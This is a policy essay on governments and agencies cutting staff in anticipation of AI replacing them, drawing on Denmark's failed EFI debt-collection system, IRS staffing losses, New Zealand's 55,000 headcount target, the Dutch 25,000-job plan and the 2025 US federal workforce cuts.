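# Cutting institutional capacity because AI is expected to replace it

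## What institutional capacity is and what it means to cut it early

Institutional capacity is an organisation's ability to do its work, which lies in its people, routines, records, data series and legal powers. Governments and companies have begun to cut parts of this capacity because they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over the work. The Dutch government, for example, plans to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15%, in an AI-led drive that it expects to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). An anticipatory cut removes capacity before anyone has shown that the AI system expected to replace it (the substitute) can do the work.

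*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines capacity more exactly for governments, as the strength of the causal link between a government's policies and the results it wants from them. It names money, human capital and information as the main resources behind that link. On this definition, headcount doesn't measure capacity. A tax office could lose a third of its staff and keep its capacity if software kept collecting the tax due under the law, while errors in its files could reduce its capacity even if nobody left. The definition doesn't favour human workers over machines. Capacity also varies between functions within one state and changes over time, according to Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?*, so it makes most sense to ask about a particular job, such as whether an office can still collect a certain kind of debt.

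### The parts of a tax office

Tax office staff process returns, answer questions, audit suspicious cases and chase people who do not pay. Much of what experienced staff know is tacit knowledge, which they have learned through practice and nobody has written down. An auditor who has looked at two hundred restaurants can tell when the takings are too low for the amount of meat the owner bought. When the auditor leaves, the office loses that knowledge. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), almost 40% of the employees who left in 2025 and the first weeks of 2026 had more than 11 years' experience, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Took Big Hits as Experienced Workers Accepted DOGE Deals* (2026).

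Routines are the settled order of work, such as sending a reminder, then offering payment in instalments, then deducting from wages. Records show who owes what. Each is of little use without the other, as Denmark found after moving the collection of all public debts into its tax authority, SKAT, in November 2005. Local tax centres later handed unprepared cases to a new national collection centre, which had to write off 781.5 million kroner, partly because the time limits on the debts had run out. The figure comes from *Beretning om SKATs fusion af inddrivelsesområdet* (2010), a review of the merger by Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office.

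A data series is a set of measurements that an organisation repeats in the same way so that it can compare them over time. The IRS, for example, audits a sample of returns for research and uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The estimate is sensitive to the method used. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2024 that adjusting for what examiners had missed raised the figure for underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS is also piloting AI to choose which returns go into the sample. This may well improve the audits, but changing how returns are chosen can make the series jump even when taxpayers' behaviour hasn't changed, and the IRS would need to use both methods for a time to detect that.

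Institutional capacity also includes legal powers. A tax office may demand documents and take money from wages, but it must follow administrative law at every step. A system that calculates each debt correctly can still collect it unlawfully. When Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman learned in 2005 that the government planned a common IT system for debt collection, the ombudsman asked the tax ministry how the system would comply with administrative law. The ombudsman received a description almost nine years later, when part of the system was already in use, according to Ombudsmanden's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI* (2014).

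Some of this resembles what scholars of public administration call institutional memory, which Christopher Pollitt located in staff, files, routines and culture. *Is institutional memory in decline?* (Cosstick, 2021) reports the political scientist Dennis Grube's view that memories can constrain an institution as well as help it, and that some forgetting may leave room for innovation. Grube also conceded that researchers do not really know what happens when a government's memory changes. The departure of a long-serving official should therefore count as a loss of capacity only if the work no longer gets done.

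### Substitutes and complements

An AI system that replaces one part of an office usually depends on other parts. A complement is something AI needs to work well, such as observations, expert checkers or IT staff, so cutting one makes the AI system work less well. The same employee can do both the work that AI is taking over and the work that AI depends on.

The IRS now selects returns for examination with AI models trained on current returns rather than on past audit results. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, advised the agency to use past results, where it has them, to monitor and improve the models. Human examiners produce those results, so a tax office that dismisses its examiners because a model picks cases well also stops producing much of the evidence needed to check the model.

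Cuts can remove the other complements too. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture judged that cuts make it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or approves what the AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). At the IRS, 42% of the IT staff have left or had to move to other posts, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*.

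Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, suggest that AI might replace staff at the lower levels of a bureaucracy, where rules settle the cases, and support them at the higher levels, where the work takes interpretation. They studied US federal employment records from 2019 to 2024. Each occupation has a fixed score, *a*, for how far AI could affect its tasks, and an agency's exposure to AI is the average of those scores weighted by each occupation's share of the staff, *w*:

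exposure = Σ *w* × *a*

When an agency's exposure to AI rose, its share of routine jobs fell, by about 0.30 for each unit of exposure in the baseline estimate. Pieroni and Rossello Roig caution that this can't show that AI replaced clerks. The occupations' exposure scores are fixed, so an agency's exposure changes only when its mix of occupations changes, and it doesn't measure whether the agency used any AI. An exposure score shows which tasks AI could affect in principle, so a manager who uses one to set a target for job cuts has not checked whether AI can do the work in practice.

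AI can also go from helping staff to replacing them without anyone deciding that it should. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (Wolfe, Choe and Kidd, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that at first drafts replies for employees, later answers whole categories of question alone, and finally allows the employer to remove a tier of service. Each step saves money. The paper is theoretical and the chatbot is an illustration, but the mechanism is plausible. It also leads to deskilling, in which people lose a skill or never acquire it because a machine does the task. By the time the employer considers removing the tier of service, the people who could judge the chatbot's answers may have stopped practising the work.

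AI could still plausibly replace this capacity. In late 2026, AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out over many steps using other software, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Much office work, such as comparing a form with a file and drafting a letter, looks no harder. But whether an agent can do the work of a particular tax office depends on the office's records, the law it applies and how many unusual cases it gets. Forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will be able to do most jobs.

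### Four dates

A cut that relies on a substitute has four key dates: when the employer decides to cut, when people leave, when the substitute arrives, and when it proves reliable. The risk lies between people leaving and the substitute proving reliable, when the old capacity is gone and nobody yet knows that the new one works. The risk continues after the substitute arrives because an office often cannot depend on the first version that runs. The employer chooses the first two dates but can only forecast the other two.

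Danish debt collection went through this sequence with EFI, the common IT system that the ombudsman had asked about. EFI was conventional software, not AI, but the order of events is the same. Under the government's February 2005 bill, EFI was due in the first half of 2007. According to Rigsrevisionen, the savings plan behind the 2007 budget removed 850 staff-years from debt collection by 2012 (a staff-year is one person's full-time work for a year). Of these, 427 had gone by the end of 2006 and 654 by the end of 2009. EFI did not yet exist then, and its first phase went live in September 2013, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015).

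That proof never came, and the government shut down collection through EFI in 2015 after serious errors, including the illegal recovery of payments, according to Rigsrevisionen's *The development of a new tax recovery system (PSRM)* (2019). In Skatteministeriet's *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131* (2015), the tax minister told parliament that the faults would be extremely hard to repair and that a temporary unit would collect debts largely by hand. The ministry expected to finish a replacement at the end of 2018, but early in 2019 the new system still lacked functions it needed. In Skatteministeriet's *Faktaark politiske initiativer i aftale*, the ministry expected new business tax debts to start reaching the new system only from 2026 or 2027.

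Unpaid public debts stood at 66.9 billion kroner at the end of 2009, 74.2 billion in August 2015 and about 118 billion at the end of 2018. Not all of this increase can be attributed to the cuts. Rigsrevisionen attributed part of the early rise to the 2008 recession, though it also found that collection activity had fallen and that the work was often poor. The minister said in 2015 that nobody could isolate EFI's effect. The planned savings were also meant to come from merging offices, not just from software. SKAT acted roughly as a cautious employer should when it held back 134 staff-years of cuts because EFI was late, and it received compensation in its budget.

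A modern AI system would probably have fared better in some respects. EFI had to wait for a shared IT platform, which SKAT only began using in autumn 2009, and for a second system whose first contract SKAT cancelled in 2008. Faster programming would have helped with both, but much less with unreliable records of who owed what or with a legal question that the ministry took nine years to answer.

When a substitute fails, the employer faces a rebuild lag, the time between deciding to restore a lost capacity and having it work again. Denmark's tax minister thought reforming SKAT, the country's tax agency, could take up to ten years, according to CPH Post's *Government eyeing overhaul of SKAT* (2016). The decision to rebuild may also come late, because the usual figures, such as tax receipts, can look healthy for a while. US taxpayers paid 13.2% more in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2023, even though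 the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff in fiscal 2025 and the Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA) saw signs of weaker enforcement, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

The direct way to close the gap is parallel running, which means operating the old capacity and the substitute side by side to compare them. People then leave after the comparison has shown that the substitute works. The drawback is that the employer pays for both.

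### Three kinds of cut

Public debate treats three different decisions as one. An employer may cut jobs after AI has proved able to do the work, or earlier, because the employer expects that it will be. An employer may also cut jobs for budgetary or political reasons and cite AI as the justification, or bring it in later to repair the damage. A press release rarely shows which of these happened, but dated documents, pilots, stated reasons and budgets often can.

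An employer that says it cut staff only after the replacement was proven needs results from a pilot on its own cases, dated before the staff left. The launch of a system is weaker evidence, because a system can launch without anyone measuring how well it performs. By January 2015 SKAT, the Danish tax authority, had measured the performance of only two of its five fully launched IT projects, and Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, thought only one of those measurements satisfactory. SKAT had saved 190 staff-years, against an expected 905.

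Officials' stated reasons for a cut are the strongest evidence when they were given before the outcome was known. In an answer to the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the then tax minister attributed the falling budget of SKAT, the tax authority, to a plan to make its work more digital, with 850 fewer staff-years across the whole authority in 2016 than in 2013. SKAT expected its efficiency gains to come "mainly" from new digital solutions, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on the financial management of the Ministry of Taxation* (2015). These statements are good evidence that the cuts were anticipatory. But saving money was also a motive. By 2017 the tax inspectorate had lost 4,000 posts to cost-cutting measures that began in 2006, according to Ahram Online's *Denmark launches major overhaul of tax authority after scandals*.

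The IRS cuts look more like cuts made for other reasons, with AI brought in afterward to make up for the lost staff. About 30% of the agency's workforce left between January 2025 and January 2026 (TIGTA, 2026). The government presented the reduction in audit staff as cost-cutting, according to WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*. *A team without a game plan* (Heckman, 2026) quotes an IRS executive telling the technology staff that "DOGE wanted to downsize", referring to the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's campaign to shrink the federal government. In May 2026, after the departures, Money (2026) reported that the agency was signing AI contracts and planned to use more AI and fewer human auditors. In March 2026, GAO had counted 126 AI applications at the IRS, 61% of them still in development, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*.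 This sequence doesn't rule out AI as a motive, since the IRS already had some AI projects in 2022 and officials could have expected AI to replace staff without writing it down. But a claim that AI motivated the cuts should be supported by a document from before the departures.

Budgets are harder to misrepresent. An employer that believes its forecast will set aside money for the substitute and count the savings only from the date it expects the substitute to arrive. If the substitute is delayed, the employer should restore the money for staff. Denmark restored some of it, and the minister named EFI's delay as one reason for giving SKAT extra resources. If a budget counts the savings at once and includes no money for a system, the forecast probably had little to do with the cut. The Dutch plan will be an anticipatory cut if people leave before AI has been shown to be able to do their work.

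A better forecast or a longer pilot can prevent a bad anticipatory cut, but neither would have changed much at the IRS if the people who ordered the cuts there were not relying on a forecast.

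## How governments set job cuts before the AI is ready

New Zealand's government decided how many public servants it wanted before anyone had worked out in detail how much of their work AI could do. The Dutch government announced the size of its job cuts in October 2026 and plans to set its goals for using AI in early 2027. In Britain, the Department for Business and Trade promised savings about a year before the press criticized its "AI-enabled" restructure. New Zealand's decision is the easiest to follow because the government has released many of the papers behind it.

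### New Zealand: from 60,000 to 55,000

By August 2025 Sir Brian Roche, New Zealand's Public Service Commissioner, was designing a plan to merge the 42 core agencies into no more than 20 within five years, with shared technology and "a lot more AI". *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), by the public broadcaster RNZ, traces what followed through 16 official documents. AI was part of the plan well before ministers decided how many jobs to cut, so the cuts were made at least partly in anticipation of AI.

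In November 2025 New Zealand officials discussed shrinking the core public service from about 63,600 full-time posts to 57,400. They warned that the country had not made a cut that large since the early 1990s and that it carried risks for front-line services. A cap on posts would show that the government was serious, but officials thought that on its own it could lower the quality of services and lead to "potential regulatory failures". They thought control over agencies' budgets was a better tool.

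By April 2026 officials were planning for a public service of 60,000 posts by 2029. With the Budget weeks away, Paul Goldsmith, the minister for the public service, told them to "think about 55,000 as a starting point". That more than doubled the cut, from roughly 3,600 posts to 8,600. Officials replied that 55,000 could increase the risks to performance and advised extending the deadline, perhaps to 2031. Spreading the cut over five years instead of three would have reduced it from about 2,900 posts a year to about 1,700 and given agencies two more years to find out which AI systems worked.

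Within days Roche backed the 2029 deadline and told Goldsmith he was open to an even lower number. He conceded that the target would need "a higher risk tolerance from both ministers and chief executives", but he wanted ministers to treat the cut as a minimum so that the government would capture "the full impact and value of AI" as the changes went ahead. He also expected chief executives to find programmes to stop, though he admitted that earlier attempts had had "very limited success". Roche used the expected gains from AI as a reason to cut further, although nobody had derived the 55,000 figure from an estimate of those gains.

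New Zealand's government set the target size of its public service at about 1% of the population, which Finance Minister Nicola Willis described as the historical norm. The current share is about 1.2%, according to Moir, in *$2.4b savings in public service job cull, says govt*. This ratio doesn't account for what public servants do or which of their tasks AI can perform. The target could still be sensible, but only because the country managed with a public service of that size before, when the population was younger and the law was different.

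RNZ found scores of pages of advice on cutting to 60,000 or 55,000 jobs, but little detailed modelling of how agencies would make the cuts, how much they would save or what it would cost to use more AI. The government did have some estimates of digital savings, in papers going back to October 2025. The Public Service Commission, which Roche heads, released them in reply to a freedom of information request. It warned in *Information request regarding advice and modelling underpinning estimated digital cost savings* (2026) that the estimates came from different stages of the modelling and might not match each other or the figures that went to Cabinet.

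Cabinet papers also included advice to ministers that gains from AI could be slow to arrive and that a tight cap might lead agencies to hire more contractors and consultants, according to Tilo (2026) in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*, which relays reporting by The Post, a Wellington newspaper. Agencies' spending on consultants had already risen 7.2% to NZ$655 million in the year to June 2026, according to official data summarised by the blogger Poole (2026) in *Hot off the Press on the SIZE of the Public Service*.

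### How the savings entered the Budget

Willis announced the plan on 19 May 2026. The core public service would have no more than 55,000 full-time posts by July 2029, 8,700 fewer than in December 2025, and the government would save NZ$2.4 billion over four years. The government made a firmer commitment on money than on the headcount, which the National Party, the main governing party, called an "in-principle target" in *Public service to be overhauled* (2026).

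Most New Zealand government agencies will lose 2% of their eligible budgets from 2026/27, another 5% from 2027/28 and another 5% from 2028/29, according to the Treasury's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026). The cuts total about 12%, before inflation or any new funding. Health, schools, defence, intelligence, law and order and the children's ministry are exempt. The government counted all of these savings in the 2026 Budget, including about NZ$2 billion from the later reductions, according to the Treasury's *Budget at a Glance* (2026). An agency will therefore lose its second 5% in 2028/29 whether or not its AI systems work by then.

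The government announced the cuts before working out which jobs would go. The New Zealand Treasury's *Public Service Transformation* (2026) lists among its released papers a letter to chief executives about the "next steps" for reducing staff, dated ten days after the announcement. When someone asked the Public Service Commission for its advice on how the cuts would affect regional programmes and Māori staff, the Commission replied that the information did not exist. Ministers had asked chief executives to work out what the reforms meant for their own organisations, according to the Commission's *Information request regarding Public Service Overhaul* (2026).

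In October the Commission asked each chief executive to prepare, by mid-November, options for a 15% cut, with every department taking an equal and proportionate share. An equal share is simple and looks fair, but it has little to do with AI, because a department that mostly processes standard forms would start from the same percentage as one that mostly inspects buildings. Tilo also reports that the true cut could exceed 11,000 posts, because agencies would have to make room for about 2,400 new roles that ministers had funded in recent Budgets.

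Willis expected many of the reductions to come from natural attrition, where agencies don't replace people who leave. Attrition is cheaper and kinder than redundancy. But people leave because they retire or find better jobs, so the vacant posts are not necessarily the ones whose work AI can do.

### What the election did to the target

The general election of 7 November 2026 left the target undecided. At first the governing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First looked as if it could return to power, and experts expected it to shrink the public service, according to The Straits Times' *Bruising election result may push New Zealand ruling party further right* (2026). The final count on 27 November gave the coalition 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to News Wire's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026). The coalition now needs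 the support of Opportunity, a centrist party new to parliament.

On 1 December the parties were still negotiating, and Willis, who had announced the target, was not on National's negotiating team this time (Chapman, 2026, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*). A new government is unlikely before the new year (Oliver, 2026, *Kingmaker or spoiler?*). ACT wants to go further and reduce 39 departments to 19 (ACT Party, 2026, *What the Next Government Needs to Do*). The Greens promised to reverse the cuts. Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, was open to merging agencies and making better use of technology, but opposed "arbitrary targets" (rova, *Thousands of jobs to go as govt overhauls public service*).

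The Budget makes the 55,000 target harder to drop because its baseline reductions stay in place until a government changes them. A coalition that abandoned the target would have to find about NZ$2 billion elsewhere or borrow it. Agencies also kept planning cuts during the caretaker period. The Commission proposed cutting nearly 30% of the roles in the government's own digital agency, according to union details reported in News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026).

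### Early service failures

Reports that services in New zealand are already failing come from a press release by the Public Service Association (PSA, 2026), the country's largest trade union, which opposes the cuts. In October 2026 the union said that the centre that monitors earthquakes and other geological hazards around the clock had shut down twice within a few days because it was short of staff. It also said that because of job losses at the Ministry of Social Development, 6,270 pensioners missed out on winter energy payments and the ministry wrongly cut the benefits of 14,450 people. According to the union, a new ministry for cities, environment, regions and transport told staff that it could not keep doing the same level of work because it proposed to cut 400 roles, a quarter of its workforce.

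The closures and payment errors are specific enough to check, but the union's explanation is harder to establish, because payment errors can also come from faulty software or a change in the rules. Understaffing that was serious by October was probably caused more by earlier rounds of savings than by the 55,000 target, since the first 2% budget reduction took effect only in 2026/27. According to Poole, the core public service grew by 2% in the year to June 2026, though individual agencies could have shrunk a great deal. The union does not claim that an AI system made any of these mistakes, and if its account is right, the agencies had too few people and nothing had yet replaced them.

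### The Netherlands: savings from 2027, AI goals to follow

The Dutch plan to cut 25,000 jobs grew out of a broader effort to make government leaner. In June 2026 Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible, described a task force for this purpose in a letter to parliament (Dutch Interior Ministry, *Modernisering van de overheid*, 2026). The cabinet also set up a commission to examine the civil service "without predetermined outcomes" and asked it to report by December 2026, according to Security Management's *Kabinet stelt Commissie Toekomst Rijksdienst in*. Van der Burg gave parliament the figure of 25,000 on 26 October, before that report was due.

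The Dutch government expects to save €900 million in 2027, rising to the full €3.5 billion a year in 2035. It will present its goals and savings plans for AI in the first quarter of 2027, and the details of the cuts in its spring budget update, according to Stan (2026), in *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI*. AI goals set in early 2027 can contribute little to savings that year, so most of the first €900 million will have to come from other sources.

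Van der Burg's letter includes several other sources of savings. He wants to standardise IT systems, scrap at least 500 rules a year and remove what he called "exceptions to exceptions". The government also plans to sell surplus buildings, provide one desk for every two employees, have departments buy more together, and reduce its advisory councils and policy evaluations. *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* (Darroch, 2026) reports that he admitted efficiency would not make up for all the lost staff and that the government would have to reduce or stop some of its work. In earlier written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government had also listed AI alongside limits on staff growth, shared operations, less outside hiring and simpler procedures.

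AI's share of the savings won't be known until the Dutch cabinet presents its AI plans. Saving €3.5 billion by cutting 25,000 jobs comes to €140,000 per job, which is high for an average civil service post, so part of the money probably has to come from buildings, purchasing and contractors. This makes the plan less dependent on AI than many headlines suggest.

Parliament has passed non-binding motions that call for AI to raise the government's productivity by 20%. If every civil servant produced 20% more, the state could do the same work with 1/1.2, or 83%, of its staff. Central government had 160,000 officials at the end of 2025, so it would need about 26,700 fewer, close to the 25,000 job cuts in the plan. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests how much AI would have to achieve for the government to cut that many jobs and keep doing everything it does now. If AI achieves half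 of that, simpler rules must remove the rest of the work, or the public will get less service.

Those savings also take time, because someone has to draft each simplified rule, get it through parliament if it is a law, and change the software that applies it. Staff who know why an exception exists can help with this, but some of them work in the ministries and agencies where Stan reports that cuts could reach 45% or even 60%.

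### A British department

The UK's Department for Business and Trade is a smaller and less certain case. In June 2025 the government published planned savings for each department, after subtracting what the department would need to invest. Business and Trade's planned savings rose from £25 million to £54 million and then to £75 million a year by 2028–29, or 4.2% of its planned budget, according to the UK government's *Efficiency delivery plans supplementary document*. Planned savings across all departments totalled £13.8 billion a year, and ministers expected a significant share to come from digital technology, including AI, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*.

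In July 2026, *Technology cannot replace trust*, a comment piece in Civil Service World, criticised the department's "AI-enabled" restructure and argued that managers should reform the civil service with staff rather than "to them". The order resembles New Zealand's, with the savings first and the AI-enabled reorganisation afterwards. But a department can promise to save 4% for many reasons, so the order alone doesn't show that expectations about AI determined the cut.

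Britain also differs in setting no fixed headcount. Officials told a House of Commons committee that "we do not have a size cap" and that their first aim was to reduce administrative costs. A department with a cost target can keep its staff if it saves the money elsewhere, which a headcount target would not allow. The British figures also subtract the investment, so they reflect the cost of new technology more accurately, provided that departments have estimated it properly.

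### Why ministers start with the number

Ministers who begin with a fixed target for cuts have a serious argument, which starts with how fast the state has grown. New Zealand's public service grew from about 47,000 people in 2017 to more than 65,000 in 2023, almost three times as fast as the labour force. Administrative and support roles grew by about 46% over that period and front-line roles by 18%, according to government figures in Chris Lynch Media's *Public service to lose thousands of jobs in productivity overhaul*. The number of Dutch central government officials rose by 41% from 2018 to 2025, and Britain's civil service is over a third larger than it was ten years ago, according to The Straits Times.

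Softer promises to reverse this growth have mostly failed. Earlier Dutch cabinets also pledged to cut the number of officials. In Britain, growth continued despite repeated commitments from ministers and an "immediate" headcount cap in 2023, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. New Zealand's coalition came to power in 2023 promising restraint, but by June 2026 the public service had shrunk by only 312 posts, or 0.5%. A minister could reasonably conclude from this record that departments will always find a reason to keep their staff.

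Supporters of the cuts also believe that AI makes a smaller state possible without worse services. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, estimated in July 2024 that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. It suggested that one in five public sector jobs, about 1.15 million posts, could go, and argued that the speed of these gains was "within the government's gift to determine". In the Netherlands, *Een overheid die doet wat nodig is* (Erkens, 2025), a policy paper for the liberal VVD party, cites Estonia, Singapore and Norway as proof that government can be smaller, more efficient and more modern. The New Zealand union says that Singapore uses AI to improve services, not to reduce headcount.

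The last part of the argument is that agencies won't adopt AI unless they have to. Roche had complained about "slow uptake of enabling technologies such as artificial intelligence" in the Public Service Commission's *State of the Public Service* (2025). Willis said, "For too long, the public service has been scared of AI", according to 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced* (2026). A chief executive who keeps the same budget and staff has little reason to reorganise an office around new software. Any time the software saves goes into longer meetings, or into useful but unmeasured work. If the budget falls on a known date, the chief executive has to decide which work to automate. On this view, a government that waits for proof that AI can do the work will never get it, because no agency will make the changes needed to produce it.

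### What a deadline can force

I think the argument about incentives is the best part of this case, and some evidence supports it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in September 2025 that governments' use of AI "trails the private sector" and that their projects "often remain in pilot phases". If agencies already had good reasons to move from pilots to full use, more of them would presumably have done so.

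But pilots also stall for reasons a deadline doesn't remove. A committee of the House of Commons blamed poor data, a lack of skills and old IT systems, and said the British government's plan for digital government lacked detail on how and when it would deliver the expected gains. In February 2025, almost 10% of English health trusts still had no electronic patient records, and an AI system can't summarise a file that exists only on paper.

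Some of the people who could fix these problems work in the back office, where New Zealand's government wants to find most of its cuts. Back-office roles there include IT professionals and information specialists. Officials warned ministers that cutting such roles without care could affect services and "the uptake of new technology". An agency that loses these workers first will find it harder to install the AI systems meant to replace everyone else.

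A headcount deadline also pushes agencies to cut staff rather than adopt AI. They can meet it by leaving posts empty, dropping work or hiring consultants, none of which requires AI. A government that wanted to force adoption could instead set a date by which each agency must have an AI system working on real cases and must publish the system's error rate. It could then cut the posts that the results showed were unnecessary. Agencies might miss this deadline too, but the government would find out before the staff had gone.

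The Tony Blair Institute's estimate has a related problem. If AI saves each of ten employees one day a week, the total is ten days, or two full-time jobs. But the employer can cut two people only if the other eight can take over their work, which is difficult if one of the two is the only lawyer. Like an exposure score, the estimate also describes what AI could do in principle, and critics attacked the institute for using AI to produce it. AI has improved a great deal since July 2024, so 40% may now be too low, but a higher estimate of the possible savings wouldn't show that a particular agency can make them by 2029.

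In a ten-month French trial, an ordinary AI office assistant reduced the time public employees spent writing by about 12% and summarising documents by 16%. If those tasks took up half of an employee's week, the saving would be 6% to 8% of working time, about half of what New Zealand and the Netherlands need. Newer agents can do much more than help with drafting, so this is probably a low estimate of what AI could do by 2029. The French government has said it will not accept an AI that replaces civil servants.

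All of these estimates assume that the amount of work stays the same. The number of staff an office needs is roughly:

staff = cases × hours per case ÷ hours each person works

If AI reduces the hours per case by 20%, an office needs 20% fewer staff. But if the number of cases also rises by 25%, it needs as many people as before, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. AI can itself raise the number of cases, because the public can use it too. In August 2026, Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and co-authors published a study of what they call "agentic flooding", a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests that people make with the help of AI. They documented 84 instances across 11 countries, mostly involving chatbots that draft polished, legal-sounding text.

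The 84 cases counted show that the problem is widespread but not how fast workloads are rising, so nobody can yet put a reliable number into the formula. Some of the extra requests will be justified, because they will come from people who never claimed what they were owed because the forms were too hard. Schmitz and colleagues warn that the quickest remedies, such as charging fees, could shut out people with genuine claims. Agencies could use AI to answer requests made with AI, and probably should for simple ones. But the law often entitles a person to a proper decision, and governments may not want a machine to make it.

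In the Netherlands, Van der Burg wants to tighten the freedom of information law because many requests are so broad that officials can't tell what people want. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, doubts that the government will meet its targets, partly because people are using AI agents to file complaints. She also pointed out that the government started hiring again after previous cuts to the civil service.

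## What followed the 2025 cuts to the US federal workforce

New Zealand's and the Netherlands' cuts are mostly still planned, but the United States made its cuts in 2025, so there is already some evidence of the results. DeSilver (2026), in *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office*, calculated from official personnel data that 348,219 people left the civilian federal workforce that year and 116,912 joined it. The total fell from 2.31 million to 2.07 million. In 2024, 192,562 people had left and 263,433 had joined. Departures rose by about 156,000 and hiring fell by about 147,000, so the drop in hiring accounted for almost half of the change from net growth to net loss.

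Other counts cover different groups. GAO found nearly 378,000 departures at 22 large agencies. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department, counted about 317,000 departures that year and classed only about 24,000 as involuntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025).

More federal employees left through deferred resignation, which let them stop work and keep their pay for several months, than by any other route. It accounted for 136,822 departures by January 2026, compared with 10,436 formal layoffs, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*. Some left under pressure. The acting head of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, warned roughly 2,000 staff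 of a "very high probability" that they would have to work farther away. They would not learn where until after the deadline for accepting the resignation offer, according to Stein, Dwoskin and colleagues in *In chaotic Washington blitz, Elon Musk’s ultimate goal becomes clear*.

### Who left

The cuts fell most heavily on new staff. Workers with less than two years' service dropped from 16.2% of the workforce to 10.3%, a decline of roughly 160,000 people, or two-thirds of the net loss. Part of that decline came from workers who passed the two-year mark and were not replaced by new hires. But agencies also dismissed many employees on probation, who have fewer legal protections. At 11 agencies GAO examined, about 19% of staff in their trial period left, compared with 15% of all staff, according to E&E News' *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit*.

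Experienced staff left in large numbers too. The IRS lost 43% of its employees under 25 and 40% of those aged 55 or older, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). Roughly 8,600 of those who left had worked there for at least 21 years, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Across the government, Science counted 10,109 departures by people with doctorates in science, technology or health, 14% of those it employed at the end of 2024. The losses reached the weather service and the statistical agencies, whose data AI systems need.

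At first glance, the cuts by occupation match what one would expect if AI had driven them. General clerical and office jobs fell by 17% and accounting and budget jobs by 17.3%, while manual jobs fell by 6.7%. The government also lost 6,629 contact representatives, who answer the public's questions about taxes and benefits, work that chatbots can partly do.

Staffing changes across agencies follow the administration's priorities far more closely than what AI can do. The US Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid, lost 92.4% of its staff and the Education Department lost 42.6%. President Trump had targeted both early on. Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew by 36.1%, though it has plenty of paperwork that AI could handle.

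The government also lost many of the people it needed to install AI. It pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The Agriculture Department official who called human review of AI untenable was describing one result of such losses.

### AI as a reason for the cuts

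The best-known evidence that AI motivated the cuts is a remark from February 2025: "The end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines." Stein and colleagues attributed it to an unnamed official who was watching DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign, but did not speak for it. Another unnamed source told them that DOGE staff were telling GSA managers about a plan to automate a majority of jobs. Both remarks predate most of the departures, so they are better evidence of motive than an explanation offered afterwards.

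According to the same article, DOGE also wanted to cut spending, end programmes that the administration opposed and make the civil service more responsive to the president. Federal workers who had sat in meetings with DOGE staff said that cutting spending seemed to be the main goal. DOGE used AI to search records for programmes to cancel, and some people at DOGE expected AI to take over jobs later.

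The orders that produced most of the departures consisted mainly of a hiring freeze and the resignation offer, according to GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes*. They did not depend on any estimate of what AI could do. Like the attrition that New Zealand's government is counting on, neither measure singles out the jobs AI can do.

OPM lost 35% of its staff, and its fiscal 2027 budget proposal then called for more AI to help offset the reductions, according to MeriTalk's report on a GAO review. This is consistent with a cut made for other reasons, with AI proposed later to help make up for the lost staff.

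### The General Services Administration

The evidence that an agency cut staff because it expected AI to replace them is strongest for the General Services Administration (GSA). Early in 2025 Thomas Shedd, an ally of Elon Musk who had just taken over GSA's technology unit, told staff that the agency was pursuing an "AI-first strategy", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future of Key Government*. Shedd wanted to give every agency AI coding agents and thought much of the government's work, particularly in finance, could be automated.

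Shedd also said that as the government shrank, "there's still a ton of programs that need to exist", which was a "huge opportunity" for automation, as Dataconomy's *Is AI about to replace thousands of government workers* (2025) reported. On this account, the cuts were already settled and AI would have to fill the gap. The plan still relied on what AI was expected to do, because GSA had not shown that AI could fill the gap, but the expected gains from AI did not determine how many people left.

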